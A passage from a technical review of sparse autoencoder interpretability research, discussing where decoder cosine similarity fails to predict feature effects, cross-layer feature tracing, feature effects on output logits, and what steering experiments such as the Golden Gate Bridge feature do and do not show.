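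The most striking cases had cosine similarities above 0.999 but never fired, because the toy model stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, as superposition predicts for rare features. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine similarity of −0.9998. The good SAE learned one direction for both. Because its filter passes only positive scores, that SAE feature fired on every example of feature 1 and on none of feature 8.

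Bal counted both as recovered only because the matching ignored signs. With the sign kept, feature 8 would have had a cosine similarity of almost −1 with its supposed match. All five inert matches in the second run also had the wrong sign, so they mainly show that taking absolute values can mislead. The evidence that a feature can have the right direction and sign and still be inert is much weaker. It includes a match with a cosine similarity of 0.924 that counted as inert on one operating system but not on another.

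The opposite pairs show that detecting a feature is different from steering it. When Bal forced the shared SAE feature to a negative value, which its encoder never produces, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. Someone monitoring this SAE feature would never detect feature 8, but could steer it precisely with the same decoder direction.

Cosine similarity was still informative. Its correlation with the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.66 across both SAEs in the first run. In the second run, among features that fired, the correlation was 0.86 for the good SAE and 0.47 for the degraded one. A researcher who doesn't know whether an SAE is good therefore can't assume that cosine similarity reliably predicts its features' effects.

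A system with 32 independent features in eight dimensions is much simpler than a language model. Its features have no hierarchy, so absorption cannot occur, and Bal tested them one at a time. Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 with 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a match above a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven matches was inert. With so few cases, the true rate of inert matches could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%. A single SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The estimated directions may share something unrelated to the concepts, though Bal leaves the cause open.

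### Tracing features across layers

Researchers also use decoder cosine similarity to follow a feature from one layer to the next. If a feature in layer 8 points the same way as one in layer 7, they may infer that the model has passed the feature along. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) compared such inferences with the results of interventions.

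They trained SAEs at three places in Pythia-160M: the residual stream after layer 7, the output of layer 8's feedforward block, and the residual stream after layer 8. They then used 20 million tokens to find triples in which a layer 7 feature and a feedforward feature together predicted a target feature after layer 8. To test a triple, they subtracted the feedforward feature's contribution and measured the change in the target. They called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

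Cosine similarity identifies some real connections but misses most of them. Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 had a strong effect, and in 88% of those, neither of the two earlier features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target. At a threshold of 0.4, the figure was still 62%. When the block feature and the target did reach 0.7, 70% of the triples had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples.

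The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates. There, 54% of the strong triples fell below 0.7 on both comparisons, and 19% fell below 0.4.

Much of this failure may come from comparing the wrong vectors. In Pythia, the block's output goes straight into the residual stream by addition. If the block feature has activation z_u and decoder direction d_u, and the target has encoder vector w_t, removing the block feature changes the target's score by exactly

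−z_u (w_t · d_u)

before the TopK filter. The target's decoder direction doesn't appear. With encoder and decoder vectors often 24 to 50 degrees apart, a block feature can have a large dot product with the target's encoder and a small one with its decoder. A fairer test of geometry would use w_t · d_u, which also comes directly from the weights.

The threshold for a strong effect may also be lenient for rare features. Suppose a target feature fires at strength 10 on one token in a thousand. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.32, so a change of twice that, 0.64, would count as strong even though it is only 6% of the feature's strength when it fires. These interventions measure how one SAE feature affects another, so they don't test whether the model's output depends on either.

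### Mapping features by their effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how features affect the model's final output. They used three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka designs and about 65,000 features each. They removed each feature from the SAE's reconstruction in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recorded the change in the logits, the model's raw scores for every possible next token. They then checked whether each feature's changes pointed in the same direction across contexts.

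Removing a feature at layer 12 always subtracts a multiple of its decoder direction, but later layers can turn that direction into different effects in different contexts.

The researchers chose two kinds of feature. Some came from the city-to-country part of RAVEL, the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues also used. Others were active on nearly every example of tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a random word from earlier in the text, applying an invented rule, or translating words in a format the prompt specifies.

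Of the city features, 10,632 had enough data, and only 25 of those had a single consistent direction of effect. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, showed some simpler structure, usually a subspace of a few dimensions. The prompt-dependent tasks yielded 239 features, counting a feature separately for each task and SAE. Three had a consistent direction, and three had effects confined to a few dimensions. The other 233 had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns.

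Each feature has a fixed decoder direction, but its effect on the output rarely lies along a fixed line. The exact counts depend on the cut-offs that Hoang and colleagues set for each pattern. Their main analysis does not test whether features with similar decoder directions also have similar effects, which would show how much of the dictionary's geometry carries through to the output.

A feature without a consistent effect can still matter. In a task where the model picks a label according to trigger words, removing nine TopK features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. A feature that helps the model copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effects would vary even if the model used it as a unit. Requiring a model feature to shift the logits in a single direction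 is therefore too strict.

The size of an effect is easier to predict than its direction. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) includes an experiment with 303 removals of SAE features in layer 12 of Pythia-410M. Before each removal, the researchers predicted the change in the model's output probabilities as

½ z² dᵀ G d

where G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to a small change in each direction of the activation. The rank correlation between predicted and measured change was 0.997. Using only how much the feature fired gave 0.896.

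G is in effect an inner product that comes from the model's own later layers, and it varies with context. Two decoder directions of length 1 can have very different lengths under G. The same formula applies to any small change to the activation, including one along a random direction, so its accuracy shows that researchers can calculate a feature's influence but doesn't show that SAE directions are special to the model.

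### What successful steering shows

The best-known evidence that SAE features affect a model's behavior comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When Anthropic researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge.

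This result is hard to explain if decoder directions are arbitrary. The researchers had labelled the feature by the inputs that activated it, and that label correctly predicted how the feature's direction would affect what the model wrote.

A feature whose activation predicts a model's answer may have little effect on that answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, wanted models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. They ranked SAE features by how well their activations predicted which answer the model would give, then steered with each one separately. In layer 30 of Gemma-2-9B, some features near the top of the ranking had weak steering effects, while the most effective feature ranked fairly low. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that the weak features fire because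 stronger ones activate them. Steering with some single features also worked better than steering with the whole selected set, so a few decoder directions had a strong and useful influence.

But a direction can influence the model without closely matching one the model uses. If a later layer reads a quantity along a unit vector v, adding α times a decoder direction d changes that quantity by α(v · d). A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to v changes the quantity as much as a perfect match would if the researcher doubles α. At ten times a feature's highest value, a cosine similarity of only 0.1 would be enough to push the quantity to its normal maximum. The rest of such a large vector would probably disrupt the model's writing, so Claude's fluent sentences about the bridge suggest a much better match. Still, the editing scores of Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAEs show that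 directions left mostly random can work well enough for an intervention.

A direction's influence on the output also doesn't show that the model treats it as one unit. In the first worked example, the SAE had a feature for "blue square" with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), while the model had separate features for "blue" and "square". Adding five times the SAE's direction adds (3, 4, 0) to the activation, the same as adding 3 times the model's "blue" direction and 4 times its "square" direction. Because the two interventions are identical, no measurement of the model's output could tell them apart. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature could likewise be a sum of directions for bridges, San Francisco and landmarks.

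Large additions can also move the activation off the shapes where activations normally lie, such as the circle for days of the week. The model's response there may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text.

A test for a unit has to look for something the parts do not supply. For "blue square", one could average the model's activations for four kinds of object and compute

blue square − blue circle − red square + red circle

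If the model only adds a colour direction to a shape direction, the terms cancel to give zero. In the earlier example with activations (s, c, s × c), the result is (0, 0, −4), so that network stores information about the combination. The researcher could then remove only this remainder from the activations for blue squares and see whether the output changes. If it does, the model uses information about the combination, and the researcher could then check whether the SAE's "blue square" feature captures that remainder or only the sum of the two parts.
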